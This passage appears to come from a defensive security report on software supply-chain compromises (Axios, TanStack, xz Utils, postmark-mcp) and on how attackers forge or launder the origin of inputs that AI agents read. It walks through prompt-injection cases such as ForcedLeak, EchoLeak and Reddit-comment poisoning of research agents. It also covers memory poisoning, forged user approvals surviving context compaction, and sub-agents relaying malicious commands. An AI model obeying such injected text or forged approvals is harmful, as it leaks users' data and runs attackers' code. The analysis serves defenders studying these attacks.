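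The infected keyv package appeared on npm at 09:35, with a valid build attestation because the project's own release workflow had built it. By 13:20 the worm had spread to 444 packages and 2,212 versions, using the credentials it stole from each victim to publish the next set. It was still spreading in the autumn, when *ChainDrop supply chain attack injects credential-stealing worm into Tensorlake SDK* (Daws, 2026) reported another infected npm package.

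The worm also carried code to copy its startup files into other repositories that its victims could edit. It recorded these changes under the name "claude" so they looked like the work of a coding assistant. Microsoft describes the files as a second infection route, which can restart the malware after the original package installation has finished.

A developer who had trusted one of these folders months earlier would have seen the same project, in the same place, with a new change from a known account. This is equivalent to an attacker controlling the real SSH server. Fogel (2026) observes in *ChainDrop* that a worm with stolen credentials can replace the content while still appearing to be a colleague. Fogel also cautions that opening an infected folder wouldn't always run the malware, depending on the tool, its version and its trust settings. The published totals count packages, so it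 is unclear how many people the startup files infected.

Anthropic was right that VS Code works in much the same way, but ChainDrop targeted both programs. Reviewing one kind of file is also not enough. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* describes an earlier worm, Miasma, that connected one piece of malware to seven configuration files used by coding agents, editors and package managers.

### Good conduct before an attack

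Reputation is a slower form of trust on first use. People decide whether to trust a source over time instead of at first contact, growing less suspicious as its harmless updates add up. An attacker can earn this trust by sending harmless updates first.

The longest known attempt of this kind targeted xz Utils, compression tools included in most versions of Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful patches in 2021. Other accounts, probably working with Jia Tan, complained about slow progress and pressed the project's overstretched maintainer to share control. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and published ordinary releases before adding a backdoor to versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 in early 2024. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor that March after noticing that SSH logins took about half a second too long. By then it had reached test versions of several Linux distributions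 but not their main stable releases.

On some systems, the backdoor loaded into the SSH server and would have let its creator run commands there. The server's key would not have changed, so users logging in would have seen no warning.

The attacker behind the postmark-mcp package needed much less patience. An impostor copied Postmark's published code to build this tool server, which let agents send email through the Postmark service. The first fifteen versions did what users expected. In September 2025, version 1.0.16 added a line that secretly copied every outgoing message to the attacker. Koi Security, which found the change, estimated that it affected about 300 organisations, according to BeyondMachines. The estimate assumes that a fifth of 15,000 downloads were active installations. Other coverage gave only 1,643 downloads in total, so the true number of affected organisations may be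 much lower.

PolicyLayer doesn't count this as a change after approval, because the package was already malicious when some users first installed it. But users of an earlier version received the attack as a routine update. Their agents could not have noticed the attack either, because the server added the extra recipient after they sent it the message. The agent's tool call would have passed a check on its arguments, like the one in PACT.

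Bayes' rule shows when a good record is informative. After n harmless releases, the odds that a publisher is an attacker are

odds after = odds before × P(n harmless releases | attacker) / P(n harmless releases | honest publisher)

Suppose honest publishers never release anything hostile. If an attacker had a 20% chance of striking with each release, the chance of fifteen harmless ones would be 0.8¹⁵, or about 3.5%, so a clean record would cut the odds that the publisher is an attacker almost thirtyfold. But an attacker who has decided to wait for the sixteenth release would have the same clean record as an honest publisher, so the record doesn't help distinguish this kind of attacker from an honest publisher.

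A long record still helps if it takes a lot of work to build. Jia Tan spent more than two years on one project, which few attackers could repeat for hundreds of packages. The postmark-mcp impostor got a working product with almost no work by copying it. Attackers who steal an account, as they did with keyv, get a reputation that somebody else earned.

### Better approvals and their cost

The most direct remedy is to tie each approval to the exact content approved. Invariant Labs recommended this for tool descriptions in 2025, and Fogel recommends it again in response to Deadbugz. A client would save a hash of the descriptions at approval and check it against the hash of any descriptions the server sends later. This would catch the Deadbugz server when its instructions changed after the third call. Immersive Labs proposes the same for project folders, where the client would hash every configuration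 file that can make the agent run something.

A hash detects changes only in what it covers. Hashing a tool's description but not its code wouldn't catch postmark-mcp, because the description didn't need to change. When the server runs on someone else's computer, the client can't hash the code. A hash also can't help if the first version was hostile.

Software that detects a change usually asks the user what to do. Willison argues that clients should show users the original descriptions and alert them to any change. But approval fatigue, the habit of accepting prompts without reading them, grows with the number of harmless prompts. If an agent used 20 tool servers and each revised a description once a month, the user would see 240 prompts a year. If one revision in ten years were hostile, the user would have to spot it among 2,400. Immersive Labs concedes that some users would also accept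 its proposed prompts without reading them.

SecurityWeek compares the folder-trust prompt to Chrome's security warning, which it claims almost everyone clicks through. Akhawe and Felt's figures suggest that this claim is too pessimistic. But a certificate warning implies that something is wrong, while a folder prompt appears before routine work on ordinary projects, so users have less reason to stop.

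A prompt is more useful if it is rare and shows what changed. "This branch adds a command that will run when you start" gives the maintainer something to decide, whereas a general question about trusting their own project does not. For configuration files, software can reserve the prompt for changes that run a program or grant new access, and ignore changes to spacing. This is harder for tool descriptions, because the model reads the whole text and software can't reliably tell a clearer explanation from a new instruction.

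Approvals could also expire. This limits how long a forgotten permission stays open, but a fixed expiry date is a poor way to catch an attack. The Deadbugz server needed only three calls, so a monthly renewal would usually come too late, and the user would probably have no new information and approve it again. Expiry after a period of disuse requires less attention, since it prompts users only when they return to an old project or tool. It would not have helped the maintainer in Immersive Labs' example if they opened the folder every week.

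Limiting what an approval permits works even when nobody notices the change. Datadog Security Labs advises opening unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment that contains no sensitive credentials. Fogel proposes fixed policies to control actions such as reading private keys and sending email, regardless of any instructions in a tool's description. Neither measure requires asking the user to approve every update, but both restrict what the agent can do. Postmark-mcp could still have done much of its damage under such limits, because an email tool needs permission to send email.

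ChainDrop provided a small real-world comparison of these remedies. Backstage, an open-source tool for software teams, had a lockfile, which records the exact versions of a project's dependencies and usually their hashes. But its end-to-end tests built a new application each time and installed the latest packages without using the lockfile. Likhith found ten Backstage test runs in which the malware ran and contacted the attacker's server. Those jobs had no stored secrets, only a GitHub token that expired when each job ended, and Likhith found no evidence that the attacker had obtained any credentials.

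## How attackers forge origin or launder it

Approvals and labels are only as reliable as their record of an input's origin. An attacker can falsify that record when the input arrives, or rely on a later step to lose it.

An attacker forges provenance by making an input appear to come from a source that did not produce it, so it is mislabeled from the start. In provenance laundering, the first label is correct, but a later step raises it above the label of the least trusted source, which the integrity rule in FIDES forbids.

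A stranger can forge an issue's origin by opening it from an account whose name differs by one letter from the maintainer's. If the stranger comments under their own name, and the coding agent copies the comment into its notes as a fact about the project, the agent has laundered the comment's origin.

Better proof of identity can expose forgery, but it doesn't help against laundering, because nobody has lied about who they are. Defending against laundering depends on software keeping the right origin label on the input through every later step.

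### Names that anyone can register or type

The easiest way to forge origin is to use a name that looks right. In 2017 an attacker published crossenv on npm to catch people looking for cross-env, and the copy sent the attacker its victims' environment variables, which often hold passwords. An installer can catch many of these forgeries by comparing each new name with those of popular packages, but it will also flag some legitimate packages, such as preact, an alternative to react whose name differs by one letter.

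Attackers can also exploit an agent's mistakes, because a model may generate code that requires a package that doesn't exist. In *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Spracklen and colleagues used 16 models to generate 576,000 code samples. Nearly a fifth of the packages in the code didn't exist, with average rates of about 5% for commercial models and 22% for open ones. When the researchers repeated prompts that had produced an invented name, 43% of the names came back in all ten repeats. An attacker can therefore find a name that models tend to invent and register it. Those models are old now, and current ones may invent fewer names. Comparing spellings won't catch the attacker's package, because its name is exactly the one the agent requested. A signature won't help either, since the attacker can validly sign their own package. An installer that accepts only packages on an approved list,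 or only those above a certain age, would block most of these packages, but somebody has to maintain the list, and the agent has to wait for new packages and urgent fixes.

Author fields are even easier to forge. Git, the program that records changes to most software projects, lets whoever makes a change enter any name and email address as its author. This let the ChainDrop worm list "claude" as the author of its changes. A project can require cryptographic signatures on changes, but then every contributor has to keep a signing key secure.

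Agents that choose other agents face the same problem. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied orchestrators, agents that hand parts of a job to sub-agents and act on what they return. One of the four sub-agents in each task had a harmful goal. When the researchers swapped the labels showing which sub-agents belonged to the orchestrator's own model family, the orchestrator obtained the harmful response nearly three times as often. In one run, it let a falsely labelled sub-agent run a program that deleted every cache directory, and only afterwards had another sub-agent check the program.

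Orchestrators acted on the harmful response in 72% of cases on average, even when another sub-agent contradicted it. Of three defences, hiding the identity labels worked most consistently, but it also prevents the orchestrator from giving the hardest work to the strongest model. The alternative is to check an agent's advertised identity before using that agent. *We Have All the Cards* (2026), which studies these advertisements, points out that too many false alarms would shut out legitimate agents.

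An attacker can forge an input's origin without using anyone's name. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes an attack of this kind, published in July 2026, on Anthropic's browser assistant, Claude for Chrome. The assistant waited for a click before running any of nine built-in tasks, but didn't check that the click came from the user. Manifold Security found that any other extension in the browser could fake the click and make Claude read the user's email, documents and calendar. If the user had turned on "Act without asking", Claude did this silently. Browsers already mark clicks made by a script, so the missing check would have taken almost no work to add.

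### ForcedLeak and the expired domain

A defender can also approve a genuine name that later passes to someone else. Repository names on npm packages have this weakness, and so do web domains, as Salesforce found in 2025.

Salesforce's Agentforce platform runs agents that work with companies' customer records. Many of these companies have a Web-to-Lead form on their website that puts whatever a prospective customer types straight into the records. According to SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*, researchers at Noma Security found a way to steal data through the form and named the attack ForcedLeak.

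The attacker filled in the form and included instructions for the agent. The agent read the record and followed the instructions only when an employee asked it to deal with the enquiry. According to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*, the agent could be tricked into putting customers' email addresses into the web address of an image on the attacker's server, so that loading the image sent them to the attacker.

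Salesforce had a defence against this, a content security policy listing the domains its pages could contact. One of them was my-salesforce-cms.com. Its registration had expired, as Noma explained in a statement that Salesforce Ben published, and anyone could buy it. The researchers bought it for $5, according to BeyondMachines.

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025. Salesforce deployed its main fix on 8 September, and the details became public on 25 September.

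ForcedLeak combined laundering with forgery. The stranger's text entered through a public form and later appeared as one of the company's own records, with no sign that an outsider had written it. The forgery was the domain, which was still listed in the policy as Salesforce's when it no longer was.

Regular checks that Salesforce still owned every domain on the list would have prevented this leak for the cost of a few renewals. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Salesforce took the domain back and now stops its agents from sending output to any address outside a list of trusted ones. That list needs the same upkeep as the one that failed, and it doesn't stop an agent from obeying instructions in the form to do other things, such as altering records inside the company. Labelling form entries as untrusted and blocking consequential actions after the agent reads one would have stopped both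 the leak and the altering of records. But because every enquiry comes from a stranger, employees would have to approve much of what the agent did with enquiries.

### Strangers' words in trusted places

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security company Aim Labs disclosed in June 2025, leaked data in much the same way but without a false name. An outsider sent an employee an email containing instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with the company's own files and put private data into the address of an image. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. The security policy correctly listed the image's domain as Microsoft's, but the service there would fetch pages from other sites on request, including the attacker's. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers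 had been affected.

Barring the assistant from using outside email and internal files in the same answer would have prevented this. But people often want an assistant to combine the two, for instance to check a supplier's message against the contract.

Attackers can launder text through public websites in a similar way if an agent judges a page by its domain. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested this in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, using agents that search the web and write reports with citations. The attack has four steps.

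1. The attacker searches for a topic and notes which pages that anyone can edit or comment on keep appearing.
2. They add a sentence to one of those pages, such as a comment on a Reddit thread.
3. A user asks a question about the topic, and the agent retrieves the page.
4. The agent repeats the claim and cites the page, so the reader sees a familiar site and not an anonymous commenter.

The first step works because agents retrieve the same pages for different questions. Across 176 questions, 17% to 23% of the URLs that three open systems retrieved were on sites with user-generated content. One system retrieved the same YouTube video for all eleven questions in a group about comparing products.

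In one demonstration, adding twelve words under a Reddit post led an agent's report to recommend a restaurant that didn't exist. Across topics, the search engine returned the altered page in 57% to 76% of runs. In those runs, adding as few as 13 words led the report to mention the attacker's choice 38% to 51% of the time, which implies a success rate of very roughly 20% to 40% over all runs. When the agent read whole threads, of which the planted text made up at most 4%, reports still mentioned the attacker's choice 30% to 53% of the time. The researchers altered the agents' search results rather than the live web, so they could not run the full attack on commercial products. They found that 12% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research pointed to user-generated content.

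Dropping all such content blocked the attack but made the reports worse, and automated searches for odd passages did not reliably find the planted text. An agent could instead label each comment by its author and require a second source before recommending anything. This would require more searching and produce fewer recommendations on obscure subjects, where a forum may be the only source. It would also offer limited protection, since an attacker can post on several pages, which raised the mention rate to between 42% and 62%.

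### A note that comes back as a record

An agent with memory can lose track of where a claim came from between saving it and using it. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes an example from the security company Forcepoint. An assistant reads a web page about travel disruption. The page includes a claim, in text too small for a person to notice, that a certain firm is the official provider of emergency bookings. The assistant saves this as a fact about how the user's organisation handles travel. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled, and the assistant retrieves the note and recommends the firm.

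The saved note had no field for its source, so when the assistant retrieved it, the text looked like something the assistant had established itself. That may make the note more persuasive than the original page, as with the coding agent's saved guess about an unused function.

Even an agent that labels its inputs can lose the label before it acts. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs continuously on its owner's computer, wraps outside content in markers and adds a security warning. Maloyan and Namiot found in its code that only the model receives the markers and warning, and no later part of the software checks them before an action.

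An attacker may not need a web page to plant a harmful record in an agent's memory. In MINJA, an attack presented in 2025, the attacker sends the agent ordinary queries that lead it to store the record, which it later uses when answering someone else. On three models, the attacker planted the record more than 95% of the time and got the intended result more than 70% of the time. A January 2026 paper on agents for medical records, cited by TechRadar, objects that these rates came from idealised conditions. They are weak evidence of how often the attack would work on a busy system whose memory is full of genuine records.

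Ordinary note-taking loses the same information even without an attacker. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) gave five small open models a claim, clearly marked as unverified, that an action was authorised, and had them compress it into a memory note. Between 36% and 90% of the notes, depending on the model, stated the authorisation as fact.

Forcepoint proposes storing each memory with its source, whether the user confirmed it, and a risk score. The score would rise with wording such as "from now on" or when a new supplier first appears. The software would hold any memory that contradicts an older one until the user confirms it. This would probably have caught the travel firm if the assistant already had a provider on record. It would also interrupt the user whenever the organisation really changed provider. A score based on wording would miss a false claim that an attacker stated plainly.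 Carrying the web page's label over to the note doesn't depend on wording, but the agent would have to ask the user before acting on much of what it remembers.

Some agents read a configuration file every time they start, so an attacker who can get text into that file doesn't have to wait for the agent to look it up. *AgentWorm* (2026) tested this on OpenClaw in 2,250 trials with five models. A single message could make an agent write the attacker's instructions into its startup file, carry them out after a restart and pass them to other agents it met. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the whole sequence succeeded 63% of the time, and 82% when the instructions arrived in a skill. The best warning in the prompt lowered the overall rate only from 65% to 37%. Blocking the harmful command stopped the immediate damage,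 but the instructions could stay in the file and keep spreading. Requiring approval for changes to the startup file would address the problem before the instructions are saved, but owners who want their agent to adjust its own settings would have to approve each change.

### A summary that drops its sources

An agent that works long enough fills its context. It then summarises the conversation, discards the original and continues from the summary. Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, examined how nine coding agents do this and found that some destroy the role tags before summarising.

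These agents convert the conversation into one long piece of plain text, with a label before each message to show who sent it. They don't neutralise imitation labels inside the messages, so a web page can contain a line that looks like the user giving standing approval for a command. The page is correctly tagged as tool output when it enters the conversation, but after the conversion nothing distinguishes the imitation from the user's real messages. A summariser that is working correctly then records it among the user's instructions, and the agent reads the summary as its own memory.

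In five agents that convert the conversation to plain text, the summary attributed the false approval to the user in 72 of 75 trials. Four others, including Codex and Gemini CLI, keep each message's role in a separate field that the text can't alter, and their summaries made this error in none of 60 trials. Both groups used the same models and faced the same attack. In another test, which used the summarising prompt from an agent called pi, the summary attributed the false approval to the user in 87% of cases with the imitation label and 6% without it.

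The agent then acted on the approval less often when the summary contained more other material. It ran the attacker's command in all five trials after a short conversation, but in only two of five after a conversation of about 263,000 tokens. A genuine approval from the user gave the same results at both lengths, so the drop came from general caution and not from spotting the forgery. Dabirsiaghi also ran the whole attack on pi itself. It worked about half the time, and some of the failures occurred because the agent's own earlier doubts about the page survived into the summary. A command to steal credentials never ran, even when the summary contained the approval. Most of these tests had only three to five trials, so the exact rates are uncertain.

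The simplest remedy is to neutralise imitation labels before the conversion, which takes a few lines of code. Dabirsiaghi also tested a check that runs afterwards. The software still has the user's real messages, so it can compare each statement the summary attributes to the user with both those messages and the untrusted text. If the statement matches the untrusted text more closely, the software marks it as unattributed. The table shows the trade-off at different settings.

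| Setting of the check | Laundered statements caught | Legitimate statements wrongly marked |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest | 82% | 9% |
| Recommended | 77% | 2% |
| Most lenient | 56% | 0% |

Requiring a word-for-word match caught nearly all the laundering but rejected at least 72% of legitimate statements, because good summaries paraphrase. Telling the summariser to ignore injected commands stopped only about 13% of the laundering on Claude and 25% on GPT, since a summariser can refuse to obey a command and still record the wrong author for it.

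### A message relayed by another agent

When agents split a job, they summarize their work at every handover. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) describes how this can launder an attacker's request so that it appears to be a trusted agent's output. In the paper's basic example, a user asks to see a file. The orchestrator sends a file-reading agent, which finds text imitating an error message that says the file must be run to be read. The agent reports the error to the orchestrator, which treats the report as another agent's account of what went wrong and tells a third agent to run the file. When the attack used a malicious web page instead of a file, it succeeded 45% to 64% of the time, averaged across models, on three popular frameworks.

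No agent in the chain has to do anything it would recognise as harmful. The file reader describes what it found, and the orchestrator solves a problem. Filters on incoming text may not help at this point, because they don't inspect messages sent within the system. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that attacks through such messages succeeded 31% of the time in a system of six agents.

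Models may also trust other agents more than they trust people. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues tried to get 18 models to install malware by three routes (*The Dark Side of LLMs*, July 2025).

| Route of the request | Models that installed the malware |
|---|---|
| The user's own message | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| Hidden text in a document the agent retrieved | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| A request from another agent | 18 of 18 (100%) |

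Models that had refused the request elsewhere carried it out when it came from another agent. This finding drew attention, but it rests on very few models. Only one, a version of Llama 4, resisted the request when it came from the user, and only three resisted it when it came from a document. A model also counted as vulnerable if just one of up to 18 attempts succeeded, which pushes every figure towards 100% and hides differences in how often each route worked.

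The agent that received the request was also in an unusual position, since its only job was to carry out the other agent's instructions. That could explain its obedience without any special trust in AI systems. The result reversed when Lupinacci and colleagues replaced the general command line with a tool for testing network connections. All three models tested passed the harmful command along when it came from a user or a document, but none did when it came from another agent, because the receiving agent took only the network address it needed.

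*PowerBench* (2026) is also evidence that models don't generally favor AI requesters. Models refused requests more often when the user claimed to be an AI agent than when the same requests came from a human, especially if granting them would give the requester more power. But an AI user is unfamiliar to the model, whereas a sub-agent's report is the result of a task the orchestrator set. Models may defer to the sub-agent's position in the workflow, regardless of who or what occupies it.

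A later experiment supports this. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) gave models an identically worded forged report in two ways. Models adopted it in 102 of 120 trials (85%) when it arrived as a sub-agent's result and in 18 of 39 (46%) when it arrived as a message from a fellow agent.

Their main experiment showed that the orchestrator often never receives the evidence, which is a larger problem. They planted forged records in a store of files about fictional people and asked two-option questions that the genuine records answered. Each forgery had an earlier date than the record it claimed to correct and lacked a reference line that every genuine record had. The table shows how many of 180 questions each arrangement got wrong because of the forgeries.

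| Product and forgery | Orchestrator reads the files | Weaker model reads them alone | Orchestrator uses the weaker model | Orchestrator uses an equal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, false expert note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, five forged files | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, false expert note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Codex, five forged files | 99 | Not tested | 122 | Not tested |

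Delegating to an equally strong model did no harm, so most of the effect comes from the model reading the input being weaker. In the last row, the orchestrator was already easy to fool, and delegation did less additional harm.

The weaker model's reports help explain the failures in Claude Code. When the orchestrator opened the set of five forged files itself, it flagged the missing reference line in all 180 trials. When it relied on the weaker model, it saw only that model's reports, which mentioned the missing line in just 96 trials. Even in those 96, the orchestrator still adopted the false claim 21 times. The questions were artificial, and the attack did not carry over to a code repository, where a single search could check the claim.

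Wang and Mannby tried three remedies in a smaller test in which 15 of 40 answers had gone wrong. A verifier that required the sub-agent to quote the original record reduced that to 3, and a verifier told only that the files might be unreliable reduced it to 1. When the orchestrator read the record itself, none went wrong. Cheaper models can cost a tenth as much per token, so rereading everything would cancel much of the saving from delegation. Rereading makes most sense for the few claims that an action depends on. The verifier's warning is easy to write, but the test measured only how often the forgery got through. In Kanaan and colleagues' study, a similar warning made some models reject genuine messages too.

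## What package compromises show about trusted sources

Some attackers take control of a trusted source instead of forging its name or laundering text through it. In this kind of attack, called source capture, the signals of origin are valid but the content is hostile. Package registries are the best place to study it. Few people read the code they install, so millions of installations depend on trust in a publisher's name. Registries also publicly record when each release was published and by whom, and after an attack the maintainers and several security companies usually publish detailed accounts. Hijacked mailboxes and altered wiki pages leave much less evidence for outsiders.

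### Axios and the missing attestation

Axios is a JavaScript library for sending and fetching data over the web. It gets 101 million downloads a week, according to *Supply Chain Attack on Axios Pulls Malicious Dependency from npm* (Willison, 2026).

In March 2026, attackers spent about two weeks deceiving Jason Saayman, the lead maintainer of the npm package Axios. They posed as the founder of a real company, invited Saayman to a convincing Slack workspace and arranged a video meeting. During the meeting, Saayman installed what looked like a missing piece of software. According to Saayman's postmortem, which Solar Designer (2026) quotes on a security mailing list, this gave the attackers control of Saayman's computer and access to the npm account. Two-factor authentication was on, but Techzine's *Axios supply chain attack victim posts postmortem to prevent a repeat* explains that it made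 no difference once the attackers controlled the machine.

On 31 March the attackers published two malicious versions of Axios, 1.14.1 and 0.30.4. Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026) compared 1.14.1 with the release before it and found the same source code. The only meaningful change was a new dependency. Axios never used it, but npm fetched it and ran its installation script, which downloaded malware for controlling the computer remotely.

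The registry's records showed warning signs. Version 1.14.0 had come from the project's GitHub workflow through trusted publishing. Version 1.14.1 came directly from Saayman's account, without an attestation, and the account's email address had changed. VentureBeat points out that npm had no rule to reject a release without an attestation from a project that normally supplied one. pnpm has a setting that blocks a release with weaker publishing evidence than earlier ones, and it should have stopped this version.

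Version 0.30.4 is a harder case. The project still published its older 0.x line with a long-lived token, so a check that compared the release with others in that line might have found nothing unusual. Requiring trusted publishing for every version would have caught it, but would also have blocked the project's legitimate 0.x releases. Willison suggests checking whether a release on npm has a matching release on GitHub, which neither hostile version had. But the attackers also had access to Saayman's GitHub account, which they used to delete warnings, so they could probably have created a matching release.

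### TanStack and the valid attestations

TanStack is a family of JavaScript libraries for building web applications. On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes, without stealing a maintainer's password or npm token. According to the maintainers' account, reproduced in traeai's *Postmortem*, a stranger's contribution led to an official release.

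1. The attacker proposed a change to the project. A workflow that measured the size of the finished code ran the proposed code automatically, before any maintainer had approved it.
2. The code left altered files in a cache, a store of downloaded packages that the project's workflows shared. Two minutes later, the attacker emptied the proposal and closed it.
3. Almost eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated, honest change. This started the release workflow, which loaded the altered files.
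4. Code in those files copied the workflow's short-lived publishing credential and used it to upload the hostile packages to npm.

The attestations named the correct repository, workflow and branch. SLSA concedes that an installer comparing them with the expected values would have found no difference. Some reports said that the packages met SLSA's Build Level 3, but SLSA disagrees. That level requires isolation between builds, which would have blocked this attack but would not have helped if the hostile code had been in the project's own source.

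SLSA also has newer source-code requirements for recording whether a change was reviewed. TanStack would probably have met these too, because the changes its maintainers accepted were not malicious.

Two other checks could have exposed the attack. The malware broke the project's tests, so both runs of the release workflow failed, but packages still appeared on npm during those runs. An alert for packages published during a failed run could have caught the attack within minutes. An independent party could also have built the packages from the same source on separate machines and compared the results. That comparison requires builds that produce identical files every time, which many projects don't have, and somebody has to run the extra machines.

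In December 2024, 17 months before the TanStack compromise, attackers used a similar method against Ultralytics, a Python package for computer vision. They poisoned the project's build cache, and its own workflow then published two versions to PyPI that contained a cryptocurrency miner and had valid attestations. Two more hostile versions followed a few days later through a stolen upload token, and these had no attestations. An attestation check would therefore catch the second pair but miss the first.

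### How the worm used its victims' names

The TanStack packages carried a worm called Mini Shai-Hulud. It stole credentials from computers where it was installed, looked up which packages each victim maintained, and published infected versions of them. According to SLSA, the worm affected more than 170 packages, including some from Mistral AI and UiPath. People who installed the infected versions got the worm from publishers they trusted.

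OpenAI disclosed that the TanStack attack reached two employees' devices and that the attacker took a limited set of credentials from internal code repositories, according to Sharma's *The OpenAI-TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier-incident evidence*. OpenAI found no evidence of harm to customer data or published software. Grafana Labs reported a ransom incident confined to its GitHub environment in its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026). At the security company CrowdSec, someone used a stolen token from a former employee's account to copy about 170 private repositories, according to The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub Repositories* (2026).

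Other attackers soon used the worm. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud "Miasma"* (2026) describes how an attacker abused trusted publishing on 1 June to release hostile versions of 32 Red Hat packages. OpenSourceMalware calls this the first confirmed use of the worm by others after TeamPCP, the group behind it, made the code public. Within days, the campaign had grown to more than 80 packages.

### Valid attestations from June to October

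In July, attackers compromised AsyncAPI, a project that makes tools for describing software interfaces. They exploited a workflow that ran strangers' code and used it to steal a token that let them add changes to the project. Microsoft (2026) found that the project's legitimate release workflow then published the poisoned packages with valid attestations, which pointed to source code that nobody in the project had authorised. Requiring review of changes might have stopped these releases, but would not have protected TanStack.

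The attack on OpenAPI React Query Codegen on 28 August took much less effort. This package, which generates code for web applications, has about 150,000 weekly downloads. *Mini Shai-Hulud hits openapi-react-query-codegen* explains that the package's release workflow started when a comment on a proposed change contained certain text, without checking who wrote it. Anyone with a GitHub account could start a release. The attacker published ten hostile versions in 21 minutes, all with valid attestations according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026).

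Australian police had arrested the people behind TeamPCP about a day before the attack. Benamou (2026), in *Shai-Hulud Trinitite Hits @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen*, could not tell whether the attacker was using the group's remaining access or had only picked up its tools.

In September, the compromise of dforge-mcp, a tool server for AI agents, with malware called GHAPPIER showed that an attacker with a maintainer's access can remove a project's own safeguards. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises an investigation by the security company CloudSEK. The attacker, who could already change the project's main branch, edited the release workflow so that any change to that branch would start it, then edited it again so that it could publish without anyone present. CloudSEK describes each step as "an authorised action taken with a stolen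 key". The attestation is still in Sigstore's public log and identifies the attacker's change.

Investigators can use this kind of attestation to trace the package directly to the malicious change, but it doesn't help someone who has already installed the package.

Attackers could exploit a flaw that became public in October without breaking into anything. Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, reports that npm recorded a package's trusted repository by name and ignored the permanent number GitHub also assigns. If the maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, a stranger could sometimes register the old name and publish the package from there. Bloom Security, which found the flaw, counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together had over a million downloads a month. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left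 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) adds that the attack worked only if the named repository had never published the package.

A hostile release made this way would have had a valid attestation naming the repository listed in the package's settings. If the package had never had an attestation, the release would even have looked like an improvement to an installer that compares new releases with old ones. Bloom tested the attack only on its own packages and doesn't know whether anyone else used it. It reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub announced a fix on 2 October.

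These cases fit the worry that attackers go where checks are lighter, but they don't prove it. Trusted publishing became generally available on npm in July 2025, so attackers had more trusted-publishing workflows to exploit in 2026, whether or not they wanted valid attestations. The Axios attackers compromised one of the most popular packages on npm without an attestation.

### Whether trusted sources are the main route

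Compromised packages are probably a minority of all malicious packages. Datadog Security Labs keeps a collection of more than 22,000 samples of malicious packages. The waves that started with TanStack and Red Hat, together with ChainDrop, the August worm that spread from keyv, took over roughly 700 packages. The comparison is loose, because the collection spans several years and includes some compromised packages. But attackers created most known malicious packages themselves, often under names that resemble popular ones, and few people install them.

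Harm depends on how many computers run the hostile code, which gives attackers a large advantage when they capture a popular package. Axios gets 101 million downloads a week, or about 1.8 million in an average three hours, which is roughly how long the hostile versions were available. Many of those downloads would have been of older versions, since lockfiles keep projects on the version they already use. Even if only one in a hundred was hostile, a single captured account would have led to 18,000 hostile downloads.

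New packages can also spread widely. CYFIRMA's *New NPM Supply Chain Campaign Identified* describes eleven suspicious packages with more than 2.7 million combined downloads. Download counts include automated builds, so the number of victims may have been far smaller. Axios's download counts may overstate the number of victims for the same reason.

Attackers who capture a trusted source do not always cause much harm. GHAPPIER had a genuine publisher and a valid attestation, but CloudSEK found no evidence that it had compromised any organisation. It may have done less harm than the Axios compromise simply because fewer people used the package. The scale of an attack seems to depend more on a package's popularity than on the quality of the evidence of its origin.

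It is therefore reasonable to think that captured sources caused most of the serious known harm from npm packages in 2026, but nobody has the figures to establish it. TanStack's maintainers didn't know how many people had downloaded the hostile versions and planned to ask npm. Victims don't have to disclose what they lost, and the companies that published accounts of the TanStack compromise may be unusually open or good at detecting attacks. Researchers watch popular packages more closely, so hostile code in obscure ones may go unreported. Companies that sell protection against these attacks do much of the counting.

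An agent deciding whether to install an update most needs to know what share of that source's updates are attacks. Even perfect figures on harm wouldn't provide this, because they measure the share of attacks that come through trusted sources. For Axios, the share of updates that are attacks is tiny. Someone who installed the latest version at a random moment in 2026 had about a 1 in 3,000 chance of hitting the three-hour window. An unknown package with a name one letter away from a famous one is much more likely to be hostile. The established source can still cause more total harm because so many people install from it.

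### How quickly anyone noticed

| Attack | Attestation | First known alert | How long it was available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios, 31 March | None on 1.14.1 | Automated scanner, after 6 minutes | About 3 hours |
| TanStack, 11 May | Valid | Outside researcher, after 20 to 30 minutes | At least an hour and a half |
| OpenAPI React Query Codegen, 28 August | Valid | Public warning within 49 minutes | About 3 hours |
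| GHAPPIER, 9 September | Valid | Public report after 11 days | 36 minutes as the latest version |

The alerts for Axios and TanStack came from outsiders examining the packages' contents. Automated scanning works on every new release, whoever published it, and it flagged Axios about as fast as anyone could hope. But VentureBeat reports that the first infection came after 89 seconds, so even that alert was too late for some users.

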